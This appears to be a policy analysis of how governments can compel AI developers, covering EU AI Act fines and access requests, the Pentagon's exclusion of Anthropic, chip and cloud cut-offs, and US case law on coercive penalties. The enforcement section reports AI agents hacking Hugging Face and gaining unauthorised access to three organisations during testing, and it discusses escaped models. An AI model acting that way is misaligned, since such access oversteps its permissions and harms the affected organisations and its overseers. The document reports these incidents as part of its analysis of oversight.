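The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four separate grounds for fining a developer: breaching its duties under the Act, failing to answer an Article 91 request properly, refusing access under Article 92, or not carrying out an Article 93 measure. The Commission can therefore fine a developer for refusing access even if its model is safe. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, made the same point in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

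The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Luxembourg's regulator lost its €746 million fine against Amazon partly because it had not shown this. Intent or negligence should be much easier to prove against a company that has refused a written request, since the request includes a warning about the fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It must impose the fine within five years after the refusal ends. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, but time spent before the EU courts does not count.

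The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so its judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own, including a higher one. In an ordinary challenge to a Commission decision, they can only annul the decision if it was unlawful. A developer that appeals a fine therefore takes a small risk of owing more, though EU judges have rarely increased fines in competition cases, where they have the same power.

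### The maximum fine at different sizes

The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is turnover, the two limits are equal when

0.03 × T = €15 million, so T = €500 million.

Below that turnover, the flat limit applies. Above it, the percentage does.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
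|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

The flat limit makes the fine a serious threat to a start-up, while the percentage keeps it from becoming trivial for a large company.

For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine also depends on when the Commission acts. In competition cases, the EU bases the maximum on turnover from the last full financial year before the decision. If the AI Act works the same way, the Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $138 million in December 2026. If it waited until January, when 2026 would become the relevant year, the maximum would rise at least sevenfold, to about $1 billion or more.

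Whether €1.5 billion is enough to secure access depends on how much the developer thinks it could lose by granting it. Suppose a company with €50 billion in turnover sees a 25% chance of paying the maximum if it refuses, which makes its expected fine €375 million. If it thinks that giving officials its weights creates a 1% chance of a theft that would cost it €20 billion, its expected loss from obeying is €200 million, so it obeys. At a 5% chance of theft, the expected loss rises to €1 billion, and it refuses.

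Without raising the fine, the Commission can make developers less likely to refuse access. Testing a model over an ordinary internet connection, as paying customers use it, exposes almost no secrets, so a developer has much less reason to refuse that than to refuse a copy of the model's weights. The Commission should ask for weights only when it can't answer its questions any other way.

Companies that refuse access also risk having their models withdrawn from the EU market. If the same company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost it €10 billion a year in sales, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. The Commission would have to show that such a severe measure was proportionate, which would be hard if the company had only answered a request for documents late.

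### No daily penalty for model developers

A fine for past conduct gives a developer little reason to grant access to its model once it has paid. EU law often solves this with a daily penalty, called a periodic penalty payment, but the AI Act does not clearly allow one against a developer that refuses access.

The rules are unclear about periodic penalties. Article 101 lists what the Commission should consider when fixing the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment", but the paragraph that grants the power to impose penalties mentions only fines. The July rules set time limits for imposing and collecting periodic penalties, but include no power to impose them and no daily rate. The references to periodic penalties may be left over from other EU laws that the drafters used as models. Because the Commission cannot impose a penalty without a legal basis, a developer would have a strong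 case against a daily penalty for refusing an Article 92 request.

In July 2026 the EU created daily penalties for AI systems, but not for models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot. The new provision, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*, covers systems that the AI Office supervises directly. According to the amendment's introductory notes on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these include systems whose developer, or another company in its group, also made the underlying model. The AI Office can impose daily penalties on such a company until it submits to an investigation, answers a formal request for information or carries out a corrective measure. The limit is awkwardly worded, but the most natural reading is 5% of average daily turnover.

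A company that sells both a model and a chatbot could therefore face a daily penalty over the chatbot but not over the model. Officials might try to exploit this by investigating the chatbot and asking for information about the model inside it. The company could object that officials were using one set of powers to avoid the limits on another.

For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, 5% of average daily turnover is about €6.8 million. Daily penalties at that rate would take 219 days, or about seven months, to exceed €1.5 billion, the maximum fine for refusing access to the model. The period is the same for any company above the €500 million threshold, because 3% of a year's turnover equals 219 days of penalties at 5% of a day's turnover.

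The Commission could instead start a second case if the developer still refused after paying the first fine. Nothing in Article 101 limits the Commission to one case, and the continued refusal would be new conduct. But it would have to send new preliminary findings and wait at least another 21 days, so repeated fines would pressure the developer less steadily than a daily penalty.

EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act both allow daily penalties. Their maximum fines for the most serious violations are also higher than the AI Act's maximum for model developers.

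| Law | Maximum fine for a main violation | Maximum fine for refusing information | Maximum daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | The same | None clearly allowed |
| Competition law | 10% | 1% | 5% of average daily turnover |
| Digital Markets Act | 10%, or 20% for some repeat violations | 1% | 5% of average daily turnover |

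Of the three laws, the AI Act is the harshest on a company that only refuses to provide information. Its one-off fine for that can be three times as large as under the other two, whose drafters relied on daily penalties to get answers.

The Commission can use a law with larger penalties only if the case falls within that law's scope. The Digital Markets Act applies only to platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, such as Google's search engine and Apple's App Store. Competition law requires the Commission to prove an abuse of market power or an anti-competitive agreement. The Commission can sometimes regulate an AI product through rules on online platforms. In January 2026, for example, it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images linked to the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting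 AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### How long it took Microsoft to comply

The closest European precedent for an order to open up technology is the European Commission's case against Microsoft. In 1998, Sun Microsystems complained that Microsoft would not provide the information Sun needed to make its server software work properly with Windows. In March 2004, the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. It fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for bundling a media player with Windows, and gave it 120 days to disclose complete and accurate technical specifications to competitors.

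Microsoft asked the EU courts to suspend the order, and they refused in December 2004. Microsoft then produced documentation, but the independent expert monitoring the case found that programmers could not use it. In November 2005, the Commission threatened a penalty of up to €2 million a day, starting in mid-December. In July 2006, it set the penalty at €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days, and warned that the daily maximum would rise to €3 million.

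Once the documentation improved, the dispute moved to what Microsoft charged for it. Microsoft had wanted 2.98% of a competitor's revenue from products that used the secret information. In May 2007 it cut this to 0.5% for sales in Europe. It lost its main appeal that September, and in October it accepted a flat fee of €10,000. The Commission regarded this as full compliance, about three years and seven months after the original order.

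In February 2008, the Commission imposed a further penalty of €899 million for the 488 days on which Microsoft had charged too much. The EU's General Court reduced this to €860 million in June 2012, because the Commission had let Microsoft restrict the distribution of some open-source products until the main appeal was over. Microsoft's penalties for defying the order totaled about €1.14 billion, more than twice the original fine.

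The threat of daily penalties probably had some effect, since Microsoft first cut its price while the penalty was growing, before it lost the appeal. But it made its final concession five weeks after the judgment, when it had also run out of good legal arguments. The €899 million came to €1.84 million a day, or about 2% of Microsoft's average daily revenue at the time. If withholding the information, or overcharging for it, protected more profit than that, Microsoft gained by delaying. The Commission had set the penalties well below the 5% that the law allowed.

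An AI developer might comply sooner than Microsoft did, because the Commission would be asking it to open its model to officials rather than to competitors. Microsoft stood to lose server software sales each time a rival used its specifications. A developer loses no customers from a model evaluation unless officials leak something or find a serious fault. Testing access is also simpler to provide than thousands of pages of usable documentation.

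A developer could still argue with the Commission over the same two questions, whether the access was complete and whether its conditions were reasonable. For example, the developer might insist that officials inspect the weights only at its offices, while the Commission wanted them on the Commission's own machines. Even a year of such arguments could make the evaluation pointless, since the developer might have replaced the model by then.

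### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned security, outside testing and how developers monitor the use of their models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

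The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. Article 101 has no such exception for models, so a developer that ignored one of these requests could owe up to 3% of its turnover.

The requests came after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July and, in a similar incident, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

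In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, says both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed in a speech that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules, but did not name the companies.

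These cases may depend on whether the Act applied at all. It exempts research and testing done before a developer puts a model on the market, and some lawyers think this covers both incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. That reading is a stretch when a model escapes by accident, because the Act refers to a developer putting a model on the market, though it makes practical sense because an escaped model can do as much damage as a released one.

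If the lawyers are right, a developer could refuse access to an unreleased model without risking a fine. That would be a large gap, since officials may most want to examine a model before its release. There is also a temporary gap for models released before 2 August 2025, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an Article 92 request for access to any named model, or a fine under Article 101. The closest case came before these powers took effect. The Next Web reported that the Commission sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months, and that Anthropic agreed to share it in June 2026. The Commission could not yet have fined Anthropic for refusing, though Anthropic knew that the Commission would soon be able to. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the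 EU's cybersecurity agency access, and that Virkkunen had pointed out that access would become mandatory from August "where necessary".

According to the same report, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Staffing may limit how many models the Commission can examine at once, whatever access it obtains. In July, the European Commission (2026) announced that it would help build up Europe's capacity to evaluate models and draw up a "blueprint" for access to the most advanced ones.

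### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies that could owe the largest fines are American. After the EU fined Google under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, President Trump threatened to retaliate with "substantial" tariffs.

A tariff could easily cost Europe more than a fine would raise. The EU exports roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year. If trade stayed the same, an extra tariff of one percentage point would raise €5 billion a year, more than three times the maximum fine for an AI company with €50 billion in turnover. American importers and consumers would share that cost with European exporters, whose governments would complain to the Commission.

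Retaliation can also target individuals. In December 2025, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country.

These threats have not stopped the Commission from fining American companies. Trump had already threatened trade measures in September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, and the Commission fined Google again ten months later. But the 2025 fines on Apple and Meta were a small fraction of the legal maximum, and a developer considering refusal could reasonably expect similar leniency. For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, expecting a tenth of the maximum fine rather than all of it would cut the expected cost of refusal from €375 million to €37.5 million.

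The Commission also has to consider that a developer might stop offering its best models in Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. A developer that did this could escape the duty to provide access, because the Act covers only models on the EU market. European companies would lose a useful product, and officials would know less about a model that could still affect Europe from abroad.

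American export controls could make it illegal for a company to obey a Commission order for access to its model. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic contained no general exception for European officials. The Commission's power to fine began a month after Lutnick withdrew those controls, so Anthropic never faced both demands at once. If it had, its executives could have gone to prison for obeying the Commission without a US licence, while the company could have been fined at most 3% of its turnover for refusing. Almost any executive would choose the fine, so the Commission would probably have to negotiate with Washington before it could get the model.

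## Exclusion from contracts, chips and markets

A government that cannot impose a large enough fine on a company can instead stop buying from it, cut off its chips or cloud computing, or close a market to it. No statute caps the cost of these exclusions, which depends on how heavily the company relies on what it loses.

Suppose two developers receive the same order, and each would gain $100 million by refusing. One makes $500 million a year in profit from government and defence customers, and the other makes $5 million. If each expects a 25% chance of a three-year exclusion, the expected cost of refusing is $375 million for the first, which obeys, and $3.75 million for the second, which refuses.

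Exclusion also tends to hurt sooner than a fine. Amazon did not pay its €746 million fine while it appealed, but an excluded company usually loses business from the first day. If exclusion costs a company $1 billion a year and it wins in court after six months, it has lost $500 million that it may never recover.

| What the company loses | How quickly it hurts | How the company can limit the damage |
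|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Over months, as agencies and contractors switch | Sell more to private customers |
| Cloud service | Within hours | Own data centres, or rent from several providers |
| New chips | Over months or years | Use its existing chips more efficiently, or rent |
| A market, such as the EU | As soon as sales stop | Sell elsewhere |

### Ordinary debarment

The US government usually excludes a contractor by debarring it, which bars the company from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. An agency must first give the company notice and a chance to respond. The rules allow debarment only to protect the government, not to punish the company, so an agency would have to explain why a company that refused an order could not be trusted with future contracts.

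Other contractors also generally cannot give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. Commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt, and a standard subscription to an AI model might qualify.

An agency that merely wants a different supplier can decline to renew a contract, which is much harder to challenge in court.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon took more drastic action in its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. It relied on two laws about risks in the government's supply chain. According to Lawfare, the only previous publicly reported use of either law was in September 2025.

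The older law, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems to address a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers information technology at other agencies too. It applies to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Under both laws, officials must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

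The public announcements went well beyond either law. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using its technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, so if read literally, the post threatened Anthropic's compute as well as its sales.

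The formal notices Anthropic received on 4 March, one under each law, were narrower. They excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors could still use it for other customers. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Contractors may find it hard to separate the two kinds of work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* asks whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract. It suggests that some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Anthropic would then lose more business than the law requires.

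Anthropic had refused only a contract term, which any supplier may do. Exclusion can therefore penalise a company for a refusal that no court could fine it for.

### How much revenue was at stake

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most $100 million a year, or about 13 hours of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so losing the agreement would hardly have mattered financially.

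The much larger risk was that other companies would stop using Claude. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration.

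These figures come from Anthropic, which had a reason to give high ones in a lawsuit. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company says it has already lost billions of dollars in business. But its revenue grew very fast in the same period, and a court order blocked most of the measures from 26 March. A loss of $3 billion would equal about 9% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, or 150 days of penalties at the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum rate.

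The designation had not made Anthropic drop its two limits. Hegseth had called his decision final, and a permanent exclusion gives a company no reason to change its mind. But on 4 March, the day the notices arrived, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that a deal would end the exclusion, but it still kept both limits.

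### Two courts, two laws

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under section 4713 must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. It won in California and lost in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing and had misused section 3252. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote it one business day after Hegseth's post. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from a different official. Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his grounds for calling the company a risk.

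The memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government stopped relying on the warning and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Lin struck down the ban and the section 3252 designation, and blocked the agencies involved from carrying out Trump's directive. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

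On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority considered this manipulation of the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. Katsas also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had given the dispute little weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

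The majority found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to hostile or deceptive conduct. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Frazier (2026) likewise objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

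The majority's best textual argument is that section 4713 uses "any person" where the older law uses "adversary". But the majority's reading covers much ordinary software. The National Law Review points out that a company that can suspend a customer's account for non-payment could also "deny" the government the use of a product.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
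| Systems covered | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology across federal agencies |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott.

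On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts rehear very few cases.

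### Cutting off chips and cloud compute

An AI developer can survive without Pentagon contracts but not without compute. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using this dependence to enforce regulation. Only developers that accept oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips to train the most capable models. They would have to notify the government before large training runs, and might later need its approval as well. US chip controls apply to exports, so applying this plan domestically would probably require a new statute.

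The Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how powerful a chip cut-off can be. In 2017, it agreed to penalties of about $1.2 billion for breaking US sanctions and carried on trading. In April 2018, the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and barred it from buying American technology for seven years. Within a month, ZTE said its main operations had stopped. In June, it agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replace its board and senior managers. The department lifted the ban in July.

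An AI developer could hold out longer than ZTE, which needed new chips for every product it made, because a developer can keep running its models on the chips it already has. If a developer had planned to double its compute every year and its supplier stopped all deliveries, it would have 84% of its planned compute after three months, half after one year and a quarter after two. This would eventually ruin its chances against rivals, but it would do little to enforce an order to withdraw a model within a week. A chipmaker could add some pressure by refusing repairs and software updates.

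A cloud provider can cut off the developer within hours by revoking its passwords and access keys, stopping its machines and disconnecting them from the internet. If the provider keeps the stored data, including the model weights, it can restore the service once the developer complies. The provider would need legal protection against a claim for breach of contract. If it resells the developer's models to its own customers, it would have to switch those off separately.

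The effect of a cutoff depends on how much compute the developer has elsewhere. If a provider of 60% of its compute cut it off overnight, the developer could halt its training runs and keep serving customers with the remaining 40%. To stop that too, officials would have to get every large provider to cut the developer off at once, and they might have no power over a provider abroad. A provider that has invested in the developer would lose money by cutting it off, while one that sells a competing model might want to.

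Officials would also have to find out whether the developer was renting compute under another name. Belfield suggests that data centres send auditors anonymised reports on how customers use their chips. Belfield also describes a scheme in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, or it may be faulty, so the auditor would have to investigate further. If 1% of a data centre's chips were secretly in use, challenging 300 at random would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

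Belfield's plan assumes that the best models will keep needing huge concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient training methods or could spread training across many smaller sites.

### Harm to customers

Exclusion also harms companies that have done nothing wrong. Trade associations told Judge Lin that the measures against Anthropic had led to cancelled contracts, and that their members had no clear guidance on work they had already done with Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Claude still risk breaching their own government contracts. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to the uncertainty that the appeals ruling creates for contractors.

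A government can reduce the harm by giving customers time to switch, as the Pentagon did when it allowed 180 days. But the pressure on Anthropic came mainly from customers' fear of losing their own government work, so a gentler exclusion would have put less pressure on the company.

Cutting off a developer's cloud access could do more damage, because a hospital or bank whose software relies on the developer's model might lose access to the model within hours. Officials could stop only new training and let existing customers keep using the model, unless the model itself was dangerous.

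### Retaliation and weak procedure

An official who wants to punish a critic may find exclusion easier than a fine, because governments routinely choose their suppliers. The digital rights group EFF has called the measures against Anthropic unconstitutional (Noble and McSherry, 2026, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*). Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but called the designation "the destruction of a company for its political and philosophical orientation" (quoted by Lee and colleagues).

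Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, disagrees. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic, but a poor one for stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work, as Hegseth's post tried to do.

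Lin had unusually clear evidence of motive because Trump and Hegseth had publicly attacked Anthropic's politics. More discreet officials could have excluded the company for the same reasons and left a judge little evidence of them.

Anthropic also had fewer protections than it would have had in a debarment. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before exclusion, but lets officials postpone both in urgent national security cases. The Pentagon postponed both, and the appeals court found that a later chance to respond was enough. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months, since officials could have spent two weeks of that time hearing Anthropic's side.

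In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 ban while Anthropic's lawsuit proceeded, weighing the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ban had been in force for more than six months when the court ruled on whether it was lawful.

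### Excluding a supplier the government needs

A threat of exclusion is credible only if the government can do without the supplier. In February, Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply Claude. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors. That was largely true for general-purpose models, as the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI showed.

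The government's position changed when Anthropic announced Mythos in April. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and NASA had begun deploying the model. Meanwhile, the White House was discussing further cooperation with the company. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. It also suggests that the government found Mythos too useful to give up over the dispute.

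Suppose replacing a model would cost an agency $500 million in new software, retraining and delays, and the agency values making an example of the supplier at $200 million. Its threat to exclude the supplier would not be credible. If the agency already used a second model and switching cost only $50 million, the threat would be credible. An agency that wants to be able to make this threat should therefore avoid building its systems around one developer, even if that developer has the best model at the time.

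Exclusion is harder to use against chip companies. Belfield notes that only one to three companies perform many of the steps in making advanced AI chips. Having so few companies to watch makes the supply chain easier to regulate. But if one of them refused an order, the government could hardly stop buying its products without delaying its own AI projects.

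## How companies contest orders, and the legal limits on penalties

Anthropic sued over its exclusion from Pentagon work but never asked a court to overturn the export-control letter that made it switch off two models. A company that receives an order can obey it, obey it and sue, ask a court to suspend it, or refuse and defend itself when the government sues. Its choice depends heavily on the penalties that would build up during a lawsuit. The Constitution limits those penalties, though less than companies would like.

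### Obeying under protest

| Choice | While the case runs | If the company wins | If the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey under protest and sue | It gives up the business that the order forbids | It can resume, but usually cannot recover lost sales | It owes no penalty |
| Obtain a stay | It carries on as before | It owes nothing | It must obey, and may owe penalties for the period of the stay |
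| Refuse and wait for the government to sue | It carries on while penalties accrue | It usually owes nothing | It owes the accrued penalties, and executives may face prosecution |

A company that obeys an order can usually still challenge it. The Supreme Court noted in *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007) that people facing a threat of government enforcement do not have to risk liability before they sue. The main cost of obeying is lost business. Companies normally sue federal agencies under a law that lets a judge cancel an order but not award damages, so a developer that kept its model offline for six months and then won would usually get nothing for the lost sales.

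Suppose a model earns g a day, the penalty for keeping it online is d a day, and the company sees a chance q of losing its case. If it would owe nothing after a win, refusing pays when

g > q × d.

The length of the case does not affect whether a company should obey or refuse, because earnings and penalties both grow by the day. At $20 million a day, the maximum under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company whose model earned $8 million a day would refuse only if it saw less than a 40% chance of losing. At $200 million a day, that threshold would fall to 4%. High daily penalties therefore make companies obey even orders that they will probably overturn, and the threat of prison has the same effect. A company that obeys can still challenge the order quickly, and Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant a temporary restraining order within days.

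The AI Kill Switch Act's appeal timetable would add to the pressure. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would give a company 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a request left unanswered would count as refused. A company that kept its model online while it waited could owe $140 million after a week. It would have 60 days from the order, not from the Secretary's answer, to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. A company that defied the order and used all 60 days could owe $1.2 billion by the time it filed.

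The company would do better to ask the court for a stay at once. Under the bill, a petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order, but the court can still suspend it. Judges weigh much the same factors when deciding whether to grant a stay as they do for an injunction. A judge who cannot tell in a few days whether a model is dangerous has an obvious reason to leave it switched off, and the same court refused to stay Anthropic's exclusion in April 2026.

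A stay may not fully protect the company either. If the court later upholds the order, the government could try to collect penalties for the days the stay was in force. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court left open a similar question about a temporary injunction. Justice John Paul Stevens thought such an injunction gave no lasting protection from penalties, while Justice Thurgood Marshall thought it should.

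Companies that obey an order may also never get a ruling on whether it was legal. The Commerce Secretary withdrew the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models eighteen days after imposing them, and a court normally dismisses a case once it has nothing left to decide. Judges can make an exception if the government seems likely to repeat the order. Without that exception, officials could issue orders of doubtful legality, threaten heavy penalties, and withdraw each order before a judge ruled on it.

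### Penalties that deter a company from going to court

Minnesota's legislature deliberately used penalties in this way in 1907. It cut railway rates but feared that the railways would challenge the new rates and a court would find them unconstitutionally low. According to *Ex Parte Young Redux* (2026), the state's attorney general, Edward Young, devised a plan to keep the railways out of court. The laws imposed very heavy penalties, and each ticket sold above the legal fare was a separate felony with up to five years in prison. The laws also gave no particular official the job of enforcing them, so that the railways would have nobody to sue.

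The railways' shareholders sued Young anyway. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), Justice Rufus Peckham held for the U.S. Supreme Court that the penalties were unconstitutional whether or not the rates were too low. He reasoned that fines and prison terms that deterred a company from going to court had the same result as a law that openly barred it from suing.

Peckham limited the ruling in ways that still help the government. He denied that people have a general right to break a law once to test it. Railway rates were different because their legality depended on a complicated factual inquiry, and the railways had not had a hearing. He also quoted an earlier judicial opinion that heavy penalties are much less troubling if they apply only after a court has upheld the law.

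A legislature can keep heavy penalties if it protects companies that sue in good faith. In *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), a laundry faced fines of up to $500 a day for charging more than the state allowed. The Supreme Court said that if the laundry lost but had reasonable grounds for suing, a judge should still block the fines that had built up during the case.

General Electric tested this principle by challenging a modern system of orders. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a company to clean up hazardous waste without going to a judge, and the company cannot challenge the order until it has finished the work or the agency takes it to court. General Electric had received at least 68 of these orders. According to *Gen. Electric Co. v. Jackson* (Tatel, 2010), fines for refusing were then $37,500 a day and could accumulate for up to six years, which comes to about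 $82 million. If the agency did the work itself, a court could add a penalty of up to three times the agency's costs.

Judge David Tatel's court upheld the system. A company could refuse an order and get a full hearing when the agency sued, and the judge in that suit could fine it only if it had wilfully disobeyed "without sufficient cause". Lexplug's case summary, *General Elec. Co. v. Jackson*, describes this as a good-faith defence that satisfied *Ex parte Young*. Two other appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges, according to Seyfarth's *U.S. EPA's Use of CERCLA Section 106 Administrative Orders Upheld*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear this case in 2011.

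General Electric also complained that an order could lower its share price and raise its borrowing costs before any hearing. Tatel held that these losses did not count because investors' reactions caused them, not the agency. On that reasoning, an AI company whose valuation fell by billions of dollars after a shutdown order could not use the fall to demand an earlier hearing.

Another appeals court had been stricter with the EPA in a 2003 case brought by the Tennessee Valley Authority. It held that the agency could not have a company punished for ignoring a Clean Air Act order without first proving in court that the company had broken the Act itself.

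In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court made it easier to challenge orders early. The EPA had ordered an Idaho couple, the Sacketts, to undo building work on land that it considered a protected wetland. It argued that they could not sue until it brought its own case, which it was not rushing to do. Justice Antonin Scalia noted that their potential liability grew by $75,000 a day while they waited, according to the National Law Review. The justices unanimously let the couple sue at once under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies.

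A lawsuit does not stop the penalties from growing, so a company with a weak case still has a strong reason to obey. Finkelstein's warning in *Sackett v. US EPA* that the ruling gave companies an easy way to escape such orders therefore seems too pessimistic.

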